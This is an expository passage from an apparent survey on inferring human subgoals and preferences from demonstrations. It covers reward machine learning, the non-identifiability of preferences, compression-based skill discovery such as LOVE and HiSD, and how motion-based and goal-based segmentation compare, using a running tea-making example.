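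$$\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a \mid s, \sigma) = \pi_{\text{Prod}}(a \mid s, u(\sigma))$$

Here $u(\sigma)$ is the node the machine reaches after the labels $\sigma$, and $\pi_{\text{Prod}}$ is the policy the agent follows when it knows its node. For example, an agent that spends three steps in room A and then enters B and C has the label sequence AAABC. It should now head for D. If it had reached the same cell in room C without going through B, it would probably act differently.

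This is far more information than any recording contains. An observer would have to watch the agent many times in every position, after every possible history. The observer could in principle do this because the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so it sometimes tries every action.

If the agent behaves differently in the same position after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. The algorithm collects all such pairs of histories. It then uses a logic solver to search for a machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different nodes, starting with one node and adding one at a time until it finds such a machine. Finally, it uses standard inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

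Two machines are *policy-equivalent* in an environment if optimal agents following them would have the same prefix tree policy there. The prefix tree policy contains everything an observer can see, so an observer cannot tell policy-equivalent machines apart in that environment. At best, the observer can recover a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

Shehab and colleagues prove that their algorithm achieves this if it has the prefix tree policy for histories of up to $|S|u_{\max}^2$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of positions and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of nodes. Suppose the true machine and a candidate machine run side by side while the agent moves. The agent is always in one of $|S|$ positions and each machine in one of at most $u_{\max}$ nodes, so there are at most $|S|u_{\max}^2$ combinations. A longer history must repeat a combination. Cutting out the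 steps between the two occurrences gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination, so any mistake that a long history could expose also shows up in a short one.

For the patrol task, with 16 positions and four nodes, the guarantee requires histories of up to 256 steps. In practice, six steps were enough. The algorithm found six machines that fitted, all of them the true machine with its nodes renamed. There are six because the solver fixes the starting node and the other three can swap names. When Shehab and colleagues used a smaller grid with a hallway between the rooms, the agent took longer to reach the later stages, and they used histories of nine steps to recover the true machine.

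They also tried stacking tasks with three blocks and three piles, which have 60 possible arrangements. When the agent had to produce arrangements a, b and c in order, the algorithm again found only renamings of the true machine. The result was different when they forbade arrangement d. The agent earned a reward of 1 at every later step if it produced a and then b without passing through d. Passing through d earned it a single reward of 0.2 and nothing afterwards. More than 1,000 machines with four nodes fitted the agent's behaviour.

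So many machines fit because the agent behaves the same way after success and after failure. It receives the full reward after success and nothing after failure, whatever it does next, so in both cases it moves the blocks at random. The true machine has separate nodes for success and failure, but the smallest machine that fits has only three nodes and does not need to distinguish the two. Preferring the simplest explanation therefore produces the wrong machine here, even though that machine fits everything the agent did.

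The same could happen with the tea recording. If the woman puts the mug down and leaves the kitchen, she may have finished what she set out to do, or she may have remembered she had a train to catch and given up. If she would behave the same way afterwards in both cases, her later movements can't show which one happened.

Policy-equivalence always depends on the environment. Two machines that differ only in what happens when the agent visits a basement are equivalent in a house with no basement. Moving the agent to a house with a basement could reveal the difference, just as offering the tea maker a flask of tea could show whether she cares about brewing.

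In the published version of the paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), Shehab and colleagues extended the results to an observer who has only demonstrations from an optimal agent. They also applied the method to a robotic arm and to real data from experiments with mice. The mouse data are a more realistic test than the simulated agents, but a mouse has no known true reward machine to compare with the learned one.

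### Choosing which behaviour to observe

The patrol results also depend on labels that the researchers gave the algorithm. These labels showed which room each cell belonged to, and so which distinctions might matter to the agent. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), a follow-up, removes the labels. Its algorithm receives only sequences of positions and has to infer the labels and the machine together. The same limit of $|S|u_{\max}^2$ steps applies.

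In a warehouse task, an agent went back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone of four cells. Using histories of up to nine steps, the algorithm recovered the machine and grouped the cells correctly, with the four danger cells together and separate from the rest. It could not give that group a meaningful name such as "danger zone", which would have to come from someone who already knew about the danger.

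The follow-up also deals with the number of histories, which grows exponentially with their length. For the patrol task, histories of up to nine steps produced about 414 million pairs that the machine had to distinguish. Storing them took almost 25 GB, though most were redundant. The active version of the algorithm starts with short histories, collects the machines that still fit and looks for the observation that would best separate them.

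The algorithm searches for two histories that lead to the same node in half of the candidate machines and to different nodes in the other half. It then checks how the agent behaves after each history. If the agent behaves differently, the machines in which both histories lead to the same node must be wrong. If it behaves the same way, the algorithm cannot rule out either half, because two different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

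In the warehouse task, more than 150,000 machines fitted the histories of up to three steps. When the active version compared 100 candidates at a time, the only machines left by 12 steps were renamings of the true one, in all 15 trials. A version that chose pairs of histories at random had made no useful progress even at 20 steps. In the patrol task, the active version needed less than 1% of the memory for its pairs of histories.

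Someone studying a human demonstrator could therefore look for situations in which the remaining explanations predict different behaviour. If the tea maker's mug were already hot but dusty, rinsing it would make sense for cleaning but not for warming. An observer might learn more from one morning with that mug than from a hundred recordings with ordinary mugs.

But querying a person is much harder than querying a simulated agent. The algorithm can look up the simulated agent's exact probability of each action after any history, whereas an experimenter would have to recreate the history many times and hope that the woman did not change her routine in response. Shehab and colleagues present the method as a foundation, not a finished practical tool. It works with discrete positions and actions, and they leave open how well it would work with limited data. Even with perfect answers, it cannot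 distinguish policy-equivalent machines.

### When the demonstrator may plan badly

So far, we have assumed that the demonstrator plans well or makes only random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. They describe a person with a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. Her policy $\pi$ is what she does in every situation, and a planner and reward function explain it if $p(R) = \pi$.

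Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy $\pi$, so more recordings would not help. They show that every reward function fits this policy, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$. The argument also applies to subgoals, because a state's description can include everything that has happened so far, which lets a reward function depend on the order of earlier steps.

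This would matter less if the strange explanations were also very complicated, since the observer could then choose the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that simplicity does not solve the problem. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Applied to the tea maker, their construction gives explanations like these:

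| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Tea | She plans fairly well, with some habits and mistakes |
| Nothing | She makes fixed responses to each situation |
| To make exactly the movements she makes | She chooses the most rewarding movement at each moment |
| To avoid making those movements | She chooses the least rewarding movement at each moment |
| To avoid having tea | She plans as in the first row, but for the opposite of what she wants |

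The three explanations in the middle are all very simple, because each is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of her behaviour, whatever that is. Running the shortest explanation's planner on its reward function gives her policy, and a few extra lines of code turn that policy into any of the three.

The last explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only adds a minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner. The signs cancel, so the woman who wants tea and the woman who hates it behave identically in every environment. Changing the environment, as with the hot, dusty mug, would therefore not distinguish the two explanations.

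An assistant that guessed the wrong reward function could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result which implies that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function will make its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Since every reward function fits the behaviour, the observer cannot rule that one out.

One step of their argument is the conjecture that the sensible explanation in the first row is considerably more complex than the simplest explanations. They give several reasons. For example, it would have to describe each human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory without finding one.

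These reasons show that the sensible explanation is long, but it could still be the shortest one available. If people have goals and plan how to reach them, the shortest program for their behaviour might represent those goals and plans. The sensible explanation would then be at least as simple as the strange ones. Whether or not this is so, it would be at most slightly simpler than its opposite, assuming a programming language in which adding a minus sign takes little code.

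A common reply is that modest assumptions about rationality are enough in practice, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope this is right. They point out that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, and conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way to pursue it.

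If the observer assumes that the woman is rational, in the sense that she usually gets what she wants, that excludes the explanations in which she works against her own wishes. It does not exclude the explanation that she wants nothing or the one that she wants to make exactly these movements, because she never fails to get what she wants in either case. To exclude those, the observer also has to assume that people want things to happen in the world, such as having tea to drink. Both assumptions are easy to accept, and almost everyone already makes them.

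Subgoal inference can work well with assumptions of this kind. Nakahashi and colleagues assumed near-rational planning and limited the possible subgoals to items in the warehouse, and their model found the correct lists in jobs where simpler models failed. Shehab and colleagues assumed optimal planning and recovered several true machines exactly. But their simulated agents were built to satisfy those assumptions, so the results do not show how well the same assumptions work for people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people deviated systematically from rationality, and note that a model that allows only for random errors will go wrong when someone repeats the same suboptimal action.

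The rinse in the tea recording is a repeated action of this kind. Modest assumptions rule out the idea that the woman hates tea, but they don't settle whether she wants a clean mug or rinses from habit, because both explanations fit a sensible person who wants tea and usually gets it. An algorithm that allows for both needs a figure for how common such habits are, which recordings of her usual routine cannot provide.

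## Choosing the decomposition that compresses the demonstrations most

When many decompositions fit the same recordings, an algorithm needs another criterion for choosing among them. A popular choice is the decomposition that gives the shortest description of the recordings. This applies the *minimum description length* principle, which treats learning as finding regularities that shorten the description of the data. Someone who reuses the same routines produces repetitive recordings, so a short description might recover her routines, but it might also recover patterns she never intended.

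### Why reproducing the recordings is not enough

Algorithms that fit hidden skills usually look for the skills that make the recorded behaviour most likely. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Options via Compression* that many decompositions can meet this criterion equally well. An algorithm could learn one long skill for each recording, which replays it from beginning to end, or skills that last a single time step, which amounts to using the original actions. Both reproduce the recordings perfectly, and so do many divisions in between.

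For the tea recording, the first solution would be a skill for making tea exactly as the woman made it that day. The second would cut her 75 seconds into 2,250 segments, if the camera records 30 frames a second. Likelihood gives no reason to prefer the eight segments in the table to either solution.

### Measuring the length of a description

Imagine sending a set of recordings to a colleague. You first send a list of skills, which specifies how each skill acts and when it stops. After that you only have to name each skill as it begins, and your colleague can work out the rest. The total length is a *two-part code*:

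$$L(D) = L(D \mid \theta) + L(\theta)$$

Here $D$ is the recordings and $\theta$ is the list of skills. $L(D \mid \theta)$ is the length of the message that names the skills, and $L(\theta)$ is the length of the list, or *model length*. If more common skills get shorter names, the best possible name for a skill with probability $p$ is $-\ln p$ nats long. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

Jiang and colleagues' method, LOVE, minimises the length of the message:

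$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = n_s\, H(z), \qquad H(z) = -\sum_z p(z) \ln p(z)$$

The number $n_s$ is the average number of skills in a recording, and the entropy $H(z)$ is the average number of bits needed to name one. LOVE minimises their product, subject to a fixed limit on how badly the skills fit the data, as measured using a bound on the likelihood. Without that limit, it could use a single skill for everything, which would take no bits to name but might reproduce the recordings very badly.

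Jiang and colleagues illustrate the objective with *Simple Colors*, a dataset of short films in which every frame is one solid colour. Each film consists of six patterns, and each pattern is three frames of yellow, blue or green, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Naming one pattern takes 1.055 nats on average, so naming six takes 6.33. They give the optimum as 6.32 nats. They do not calculate the figures for the alternatives below, but these follow from their formula.

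| What one skill covers | Skills per film | Nats per skill | Message length in nats | Entries in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 18 | 1.055 | 19.0 | 3 |
| One pattern | 6 | 1.055 | 6.33 | 3 |
| Two patterns | 3 | 2.110 | 6.33 | up to 9 |
| Three patterns | 2 | 3.165 | 6.33 | up to 27 |
| A whole film | 1 | 6.330 | 6.33 | up to 729 |

The formula clearly rules out one skill per frame, which makes the message three times as long, but not one skill per film. The patterns are independent of each other, so naming a whole film takes exactly the same message length as naming its six patterns in turn.

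The only disadvantage of the longer skills is that they need a longer list. There are $3^6 = 729$ possible films. If writing down the colour of one frame takes $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ nats, a list of the three patterns takes about 10 nats and a list of all 729 films takes about 14,400.

LOVE does not minimise the length of the list of skills. Jiang and colleagues leave that for future work and suggest that neural networks tend towards simple solutions anyway. They also allow only ten skills, which rules out a list of 729 but not a list of nine pairs, and the message for the nine pairs would be no longer than the message for single patterns. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024), which combines compression with guidance from language, also caps the number of skills instead of measuring the length of the list.

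These ties matter for inferring what a demonstrator intended because they occur between levels of nesting. The message is equally short whether the units are small routines or long sequences of those routines, so something else, such as the cap on the list, has to determine the level.

A fixed routine is an even harder case. Suppose the tea maker performs the same steps in the same order every day, and the state of the kitchen always shows what she will do next. If her routine were divided into eight equally common skills, naming them would take $8 \times \ln 8 = 16.6$ nats per recording. A single skill called "make tea" would take none, since your colleague would always know which skill came next. Judged by message length alone, it is therefore best to leave her routine undivided.

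### What LOVE recovered

On Simple Colors, Jiang and colleagues compared LOVE with variational temporal abstraction (VTA), which uses a similar model but only maximises likelihood. Both fitted the films about equally well. LOVE's messages averaged 6.34 nats, very close to the optimum. VTA's averaged 7.58 because some of its segments split a pattern or spanned several. LOVE occasionally went below the optimum, which it could do only by reproducing the films imperfectly.

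In a variant of the dataset, a yellow pattern turns purple if the pattern before it was yellow or blue. Viewers see four colours, but the shortest code has three skills, one of which produces yellow or purple depending on the previous pattern. Compression can therefore group things that look different if the context explains the difference. A person's subgoals often require this kind of grouping, since "get the milk" involves different movements depending on where the milk is.

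The more relevant test used a grid of 100 cells, where an agent walked around walls and picked up objects. The demonstrator was a search program that had to collect three objects in a set order in each task. Jiang and colleagues gave LOVE 2,000 of the program's recordings without the lists of objects. They then checked whether LOVE's boundaries fell just after the agent picked up one object and before it went for the next.

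| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| VTA | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| DDO | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| VTA, at least three steps per skill | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| DDO, at least three steps per skill | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Precision is the share of proposed boundaries that were correct, recall is the share of correct boundaries that the method found, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Discovery of deep options (DDO) also maximises likelihood. DDO and VTA both converged on the single-step solution, placing boundaries almost everywhere, so they found nearly all the correct boundaries along with four times as many wrong ones. All the methods still learned to reconstruct the demonstrations.

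Jiang and colleagues helped LOVE by requiring each skill to last at least three steps during training, because training tended to get stuck on single-step skills even though they score badly on LOVE's objective. The same requirement barely improved the other methods, so it doesn't explain LOVE's advantage. LOVE's skills also helped an agent learn new tasks, but this is evidence that they are useful, not that they match what the demonstrators intended.

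The boundary scores are better evidence about intention than those from most boundary tests, because the researchers set the demonstrator program's subgoals themselves. LOVE found where each subgoal ended without seeing the lists, but it did not find what the subgoals were. Each subgoal was to collect a particular kind of object, such as a tree or a diamond, whereas each LOVE skill picked up every kind about equally often. The skills often differed by direction instead. One, for example, mostly collected objects above the agent.

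Direction may simply have taken fewer nats to encode than the kind of object. If the ten kinds of object were equally common targets, naming the kind would take $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats. LOVE ended up using only seven of its ten skills, and naming one of seven takes at most $\ln 7 = 1.95$ nats. If so, the shorter description misrepresented the subgoals. An assistant that relied on it could predict that the agent was about to fetch something from above, but not work out what to bring if someone rearranged the objects.

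### Building a hierarchy from repeated sequences

LOVE produces a flat series of segments. Harvey and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Skill Discovery (HiSD), also uses compression to nest segments, by replacing recurring pairs of segment labels with new symbols. It joins the labels from all the recordings into one string, with a marker between recordings, then shortens the string with a modified version of the Sequitur algorithm.

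If a new symbol is used only once, Sequitur replaces it with its contents. Harvey and colleagues added the restriction that no new symbol may include a marker, so the end of one recording never merges with the start of the next.

Suppose the tea maker adds milk before sugar on Monday and sugar before milk on Tuesday:

- Monday: teabag, water, lift bag, milk, sugar, stir
- Tuesday: teabag, water, lift bag, sugar, milk, stir

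Sequitur replaces "teabag, water" with a new symbol. Because "lift bag" follows that symbol on both days, it then replaces the longer sequence with another symbol. The first symbol now occurs only once, so Sequitur removes it. Both recordings become "brew" followed by three separate steps, although a person would have to supply the name "brew". The result looks very much like something the woman might have had in mind.

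If she had added the milk first on both days, Sequitur would have put all six steps into one unit with no smaller units inside it. "Brew" appears as a unit only because the order of the later steps varied. Her intentions could have been the same in both cases.

One of Harvey and colleagues' tasks has the same property. In Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, an agent collects wood, builds a workbench, makes a wooden pickaxe, and uses it to get stone for a stone pickaxe. Making the wooden pickaxe is an obvious intermediate goal, but in the version where the steps always come in the same order, the reference hierarchy has no separate unit for it. The sizes Harvey and colleagues report fit only a tree with seven steps directly under a single unit.

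The table compares HiSD with two earlier methods, OMPN and CompILE, on 500 recordings per task. It gives the average intersection over union, which is the time shared by a predicted and a reference segment divided by the time covered by either. The last two columns show how many different trees the 500 recordings produced.

| Task | HiSD | OMPN | CompILE | Reference trees | HiSD trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
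| Collect wood and stone in any order | 63% | 75% | 76% | 9 | 9 |
| Stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66% | 30% | 45% | 1 | 36 |
| Stone pickaxe, varied order | 59% | 27% | 32% | 7 | 47 |
| Six different goals | 62% | 49% | 56% | 5 | 13 |
| Minecraft, 14 kinds of skill | 38% | 14% | 6% | 151 | 500 |
| Minecraft, 44 kinds of skill | 31% | 14% | 6% | 293 | 500 |

HiSD did worse than the other two methods on the simplest task. It did better on the rest, even though it used only images and the others also received the agent's actions and the correct order of the subtasks. Its trees were also more consistent than those of OMPN, which produced at least 391 different trees for each task.

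The tree counts are less informative than they look. On the simplest task, HiSD and the reference each had nine trees, but HiSD's averaged 4.7 nodes and the reference trees averaged 6.0, so they cannot all have been the same. More importantly, Harvey and colleagues made the reference trees by running the same modified Sequitur on correct labels. The comparison therefore measures how much the segmentation errors changed the trees, but not whether compression finds the right hierarchy, because compression also produced the reference trees.

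Sequitur has no tolerance for noise, so one mislabelled segment can prevent it from recognising a routine it has already seen. As a result, HiSD built a different tree for each of the 500 Minecraft recordings, although the agent had the same task every time. Harvey and colleagues suggest replacing Sequitur with a probabilistic grammar, which could treat near-matches as versions of the same routine.

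HiSD must also be given the maximum number of skills. When Harvey and colleagues raised that number from two to three on the wood and stone task, the overlap fell from 72% to 40%. On the fixed-order pickaxe task, the overlap was 78% with the correct number, five, but 47% with six and 76% with seven. These figures are noisy because they come from single runs, but they suggest that a small change in this maximum can greatly alter the decomposition.

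### When the shortest description matches the demonstrator's plan

Compression is most likely to find a person's subgoals when they use the same routines in different combinations. In LOVE's grid, the program might head for any of several objects after picking one up, so its behaviour became hard to predict at exactly the points where one subgoal ended and the next began. Someone who boils water for tea, coffee and soup gives an algorithm similar evidence that boiling water is a unit.

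There is also some evidence that people organise their own plans for reuse. Plans are usually hidden, so in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) asked people to write programs in a language with explicit hierarchical structure, which makes their decompositions visible. An earlier study, *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (2018), used the puzzle game Lightbot, where a program of 13 instructions can generate 38 actions if it stores repeated sequences as sub-processes. It concluded that people care more about a short program than about a short series of actions.

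But a person's routines may compress other recordings better than the ones available to an algorithm. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to build a series of black-and-white patterns from simple shapes and operations such as reflecting or overlapping. Participants could save anything they had built as a "helper" and reuse it later, and all but two saved at least one.

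For half the participants, each new pattern extended an earlier one, so it made sense to save whatever would have shortened the previous solutions. The other half saw patterns in groups of four, all built from the same hidden shape. After the first pattern in a group, the hidden shape had appeared only once, so saving it had no special advantage for compressing past solutions.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues scored each set of helpers by how much it would shorten the solutions to the whole series, including patterns still to come. In the first experiment, people's helpers and those chosen by compressing past solutions both came close to the best possible score. In the second, people's helpers scored higher than those chosen by compressing past solutions and almost matched helpers chosen with hindsight, so people seem to have anticipated what they would need.

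The comparison used the helpers that participants as a group saved most often, so it is weaker evidence about any one person's plan. Hernandez Cano and colleagues also did not build a model that makes the predictions they attribute to people. If they are right, though, a demonstrator may treat "boil water" as a unit because she expects to make soup next week, even though every recording so far shows tea.

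People are also unlikely to find the shortest description of their own behaviour. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that choosing even the single best helper is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models people as building routines one sequence at a time, with limited memory and limited ability to revise earlier choices. On that view, two people could form different units for the same task because they learned its parts in a different order.

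Observers may not look for the shortest description either. Ho, Sanborn and colleagues (2018) note in *Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction* that people interpret others' actions in terms of a program the actor was probably running, but may judge programs by criteria other than length.

### One-off goals, shared habits and the choice of language

Even a perfect search for the shortest description can get the demonstrator's subgoals wrong, as the smallest reward machine did in the block-stacking task. A subgoal that she pursues only once is one example. Suppose a group of $k$ steps occurs $n$ times. Writing it out every time takes $nk$ symbols, while defining it once and then referring to it takes $k + n$. Grouping the steps therefore saves

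$$nk - k - n$$

symbols. For three steps that occur ten times, this is 17. For steps that occur once, it is always −1, however many steps there are. If the tea maker one morning gets out a tray, puts a biscuit on it and sets the mug beside it for a sick neighbour, "prepare a tray" is plainly one of her subgoals. Compression would leave it as three unconnected steps.

*SkillZip* (2026), a method for shortening the written skills that AI agents use, addresses a similar danger. It requires the shortened text to keep any rule that appears only once, because a rare condition can still be essential. This requirement had to be added separately, since brevity alone would favour deleting such rules.

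Habits cause the opposite mistake. Rinsing the mug takes three steps: pouring, swirling and tipping. In 100 recordings, grouping them saves $300 - 3 - 100 = 197$ symbols. It would save the same number if the woman still rinsed the mug because she was worried about dust. Recording other people doesn't help if they share the habit, because grouping repeated steps saves symbols whatever the reason for the repetition. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that LOVE might learn noisy or unhelpful behaviour from less carefully chosen data.

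They chose compression because they expected reusable skills to speed up learning, not as a theory of intention. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) later derived LOVE's objective from a theory about that speedup. *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) goes further, using description length to reward an agent during training, where there is no demonstrator to interpret.

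The result also depends on the language used to describe the demonstrations. The tea maker pours something into the kettle or the mug four times: water from the jug, hot water for the rinse, hot water for the tea, and milk. If the language describes arm movements, and each pour consists of grasping, lifting, tilting and lowering, a single "pour" skill replaces 16 symbols with 8. If the language describes what is in the mug, adding water and adding milk are different events, and grouping them saves much less.

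Both descriptions are accurate, and each could be the shortest in its own language. The first describes her technique, and the second is closer to what she wanted. An analyst might pick the second because people usually care more about what is in the mug than about how their arm moves. That choice is probably right, but it rests on what the analyst already knows about people making tea, not on compressing the recordings.

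## Whether automatic segmentation follows motion or goals

An algorithm that segments the tea recording by arm movement may place boundaries differently from one that segments it by what is in the mug. Many robotics systems use movement because a robot can record its own arm's position and grip without interpreting anything. The resulting boundaries mark changes in how the demonstrator moves, which may not be changes in what she is trying to do.

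### How movement produces boundaries

The simplest methods apply a threshold. An algorithm can place a boundary wherever the hand almost stops, assuming that people finish one movement before starting the next. It can also place one when a gripper opens or closes, or when a force sensor registers contact.

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AC-VLA*, use both grip and speed to prepare training data for robots that follow written instructions. Their rule places a boundary at time step $t$ if

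$$g_t \neq g_{t-1} \quad \text{or} \quad D_t < \epsilon$$

Here $g_t$ records whether the gripper is open or closed, and $D_t$ is the average distance the gripper moves per time step over a short window. The threshold $\epsilon$ comes from clustering the training recordings. This rule places a boundary wherever the gripper opens, closes or nearly stops moving.

A rule like this cannot detect a change from one smooth movement to another. Switching dynamical models can, because they assume that each kind of segment has its own rule for predicting the next moment from the current one:

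$$x_t = A_{z_t}\, x_{t-1} + e_t$$

The vector $x_t$ contains the position and velocity of the hand, $z_t$ is the kind of segment, $A_{z_t}$ is the matrix used to predict motion in that kind of segment, and $e_t$ is random error. While the tea maker carries a spoon across the counter, a matrix for straight-line movement predicts her hand's motion well. Once she starts stirring, a matrix for circular movement predicts it better, so the algorithm switches to that matrix and places a boundary there, even if her hand never slowed down.

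Around 2012, Scott Niekum and colleagues divided robot demonstrations using a model of this kind, the beta process autoregressive hidden Markov model (BP-AR-HMM). The beta process lets the algorithm infer how many kinds of segment there are, and lets recordings share some kinds without sharing all of them. A few years later, Sanjay Krishnan and colleagues developed transition state clustering, which collects the states in which the motion switches, groups similar switches from different recordings, and discards groups that appear in too few recordings. For the tea maker, this would remove a single fumble with the sugar but keep the rinse, because she rinses the mug every time.

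### The boundaries in the tea recording

Suppose the woman does everything with one hand, and an algorithm treats that hand as the gripper in Peng and colleagues' rule. The table gives a plausible time, in seconds, for each boundary. The rule flags every time step in which the hand is nearly still, so the table lists each still period once, at its start.

| Step | Hand closes | Hand nearly stops | Hand opens |
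|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the kettle and switch it on | 2 (jug) | 5 (pouring), 13 (pressing the switch) | 11 |
| Rinse the mug | 15 (kettle), 18 (mug) | 16 (pouring) | 17, 22 |
| Put the teabag in | 26 | | 29 |
| Fill the mug | 31 | 33 (pouring) | 41 |
| Lift the teabag out | 45 | | 50 |
| Add milk | 52 | 53 (pouring) | 57 |
| Add sugar | 62 | | 65 |
| Stir | 68 | | 74 |

The rule places 23 boundaries. The original description of the recording had eight steps, and the rule puts a boundary within a second of each of the seven changes between them. Many of the other 16 boundaries are reasonable at a finer level, since she does pick up the kettle in order to pour. But the rule gives no reason to prefer the boundary at second 57, when she has finished adding the milk, to the one at second 53, when she has only started.

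It also treats the kettle the same way at seconds 15 and 31. Her hand closes, nearly stops and opens both times. Those signals don't show that she pours away the first lot of water and brews tea with the second.

### Four cases that separate motion from goals

The argument against motion-based methods is that they find regularities of movement, which don't necessarily correspond to separate goals. The algorithm can't detect a change in the woman's goal if her movements stay the same, and it may place a boundary when her movements change even if she is still pursuing the same goal.

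| Case | Example | What a motion-based method would do |
|---|---|---|
| Same motion, different goals | She pours from the kettle to rinse the mug and later to brew the tea | Treat both pours as the same skill |
| Same goal, different motions | She sweetens the tea with a cube one day and a spoonful of loose sugar the next | Treat them as different skills |
| A pause without a change of goal | She stops with the milk carton in mid-air to listen to the news | Place a boundary at the pause |
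| A change of goal without a pause | She stirs to dissolve the sugar, then keeps stirring to cool the tea | Place no boundary |

The extra boundary at the pause with the milk is easier to correct than the missing boundary in the stirring. An algorithm could merge the segments before and after the pause, perhaps because a vision-language model gives both the same label. Nothing in the stirring movement shows where the missing boundary should go.

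*DDCO*, by Krishnan, Fox and colleagues, shows how much the segments can depend on the way an algorithm models movement. The method adapts DDO, one of the likelihood-based methods compared with LOVE, to continuous robot movements. In one task, the demonstrator was a motion planner that used a simulated arm to push a box to a target on its left or right. Krishnan and colleagues used five skills when each was a simple linear rule, but two when each was a small neural network. With camera images as input, they used four skills for one type of network and two for another.

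The planner's goal was the same throughout, so these numbers cannot all be counts of its subgoals. A simple rule covers less of a complicated movement, so the algorithm needs more rules. When the input was positions and angles, the number of skills that best predicted held-out recordings also gave the best performance. That number was therefore a sensible choice for controlling the arm, whether or not it matched anything in the planner.

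A more direct test of an algorithm would have the experimenter set the demonstrators' goals. Half could stir tea until the sugar dissolved, then keep stirring until the tea was cool enough to drink. The other half could stir unsweetened tea for the same length of time, just to cool it. An algorithm that follows goals should place a boundary within the first group's stirring but not the second's. If it places the same boundaries for both groups, it is following the motion.

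### How people divide motion when they know or guess the goal

Psychologists have run roughly this kind of experiment on people, usually by asking viewers to press a button whenever one meaningful part of an activity ends and another begins. *Using movement and intentions to understand simple events* (Zacks, 2004) reports three experiments in which viewers divided simple animations into parts. Some of the animations moved at random, and others came from goal-directed human activity. Features of the movement predicted where viewers placed boundaries in every condition, but more strongly when the movement was random.

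Killingsworth et al. (2011) describe a comparison from the same work in which all viewers saw randomly generated movements of two-dimensional shapes and only their beliefs about the movements differed. Viewers told that the shapes represented people in a room divided the movement into fewer, larger units than viewers told that it was random. The second group's boundaries lined up with specific features of the movement.

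So people's beliefs about an actor's goals, as well as the movement itself, affect where they see boundaries. But the shapes had no goals to identify, even for the viewers who thought they were watching people, so the experiment doesn't show that people infer goals correctly.

Moving shapes also give viewers little to go on except movement. Sun and McDougle (2025) note that earlier studies found a closer link between boundaries and low-level features for abstract shapes than for meaningful videos. But *Using movement and intentions to understand human activity* reports three experiments that magnetically tracked a real actor's body, and changes in his movement were still strongly associated with viewers' boundaries. The association was stronger for small units than for large ones. Zacks had found the opposite for the animations, so it is unclear whether movement matters more for small or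 large units.

In *A Goal Bias in Action*, Levine, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2017) tried to disrupt the movement while keeping the goals. They used a silent 172-second film of the figure skater Michelle Kwan's short programme at the 1998 Olympics. This is a useful test because the rules required eight elements, such as jumps and spins, so her goals are fairly clear.

First, ten skating trainers named the elements and marked where each began and ended, rewinding as often as they liked. All ten named the same six elements. For those six, the trainers' marks spanned 1.85 seconds on average for an ending and 3.28 seconds for a beginning, so they agreed more closely about endings.

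Other people then watched the film once and pressed a key at each boundary. The 25 skaters and trainers marked an average of 5.56 of the six endings and 3.92 of the six beginnings. About 69% of their key presses fell within the ranges the first trainers had given, compared with 28% expected by chance. For novices who had not seen the routine before, the figure was 50%, so they found many of the same boundaries with little knowledge of skating.

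Finally, 24 new novices watched the film in reverse, which turned landings into take-offs and made each movement harder to predict from the one before. Levine and colleagues expected these novices' boundaries to match the trainers' marks less well than those of novices who had watched the film forwards, but they found no difference. Most participants were surprised to learn that the film had run backwards.

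Levine and colleagues suggest that the novices recognised cohesive movements, since a spin looks like one continuous pattern in either direction. That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case that viewers were detecting intentions, because cohesion is a property of movement. A switching dynamical model could also treat a spin as one segment without information about what the skater intended.

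The reversed film also shows that viewers can find the right units but be confidently wrong about the goals. They still marked more endings than beginnings, but what looked like the end of a jump was Kwan's takeoff, which she had intended as the start.

The clearest evidence that viewers use more than visible changes comes from *People can reliably detect action changes and goal changes during naturalistic perception* (Su and Swallow, 2024). The data came from 135 students who watched someone tidy an office and someone wash laundry. Cameras had filmed both activities from across the room and from the actor's forehead. Some students pressed a key whenever the actor's action changed, and others whenever the actor's goal changed. All also marked events, which they could define as they liked.

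The students marked about 18 action changes a minute but only about 4 goal changes. At those rates, a 75-second recording would have about 23 action changes and 5 goal changes. The 23 boundaries in the tea example are clearly on the scale of actions, though they aren't evidence because the times are invented.

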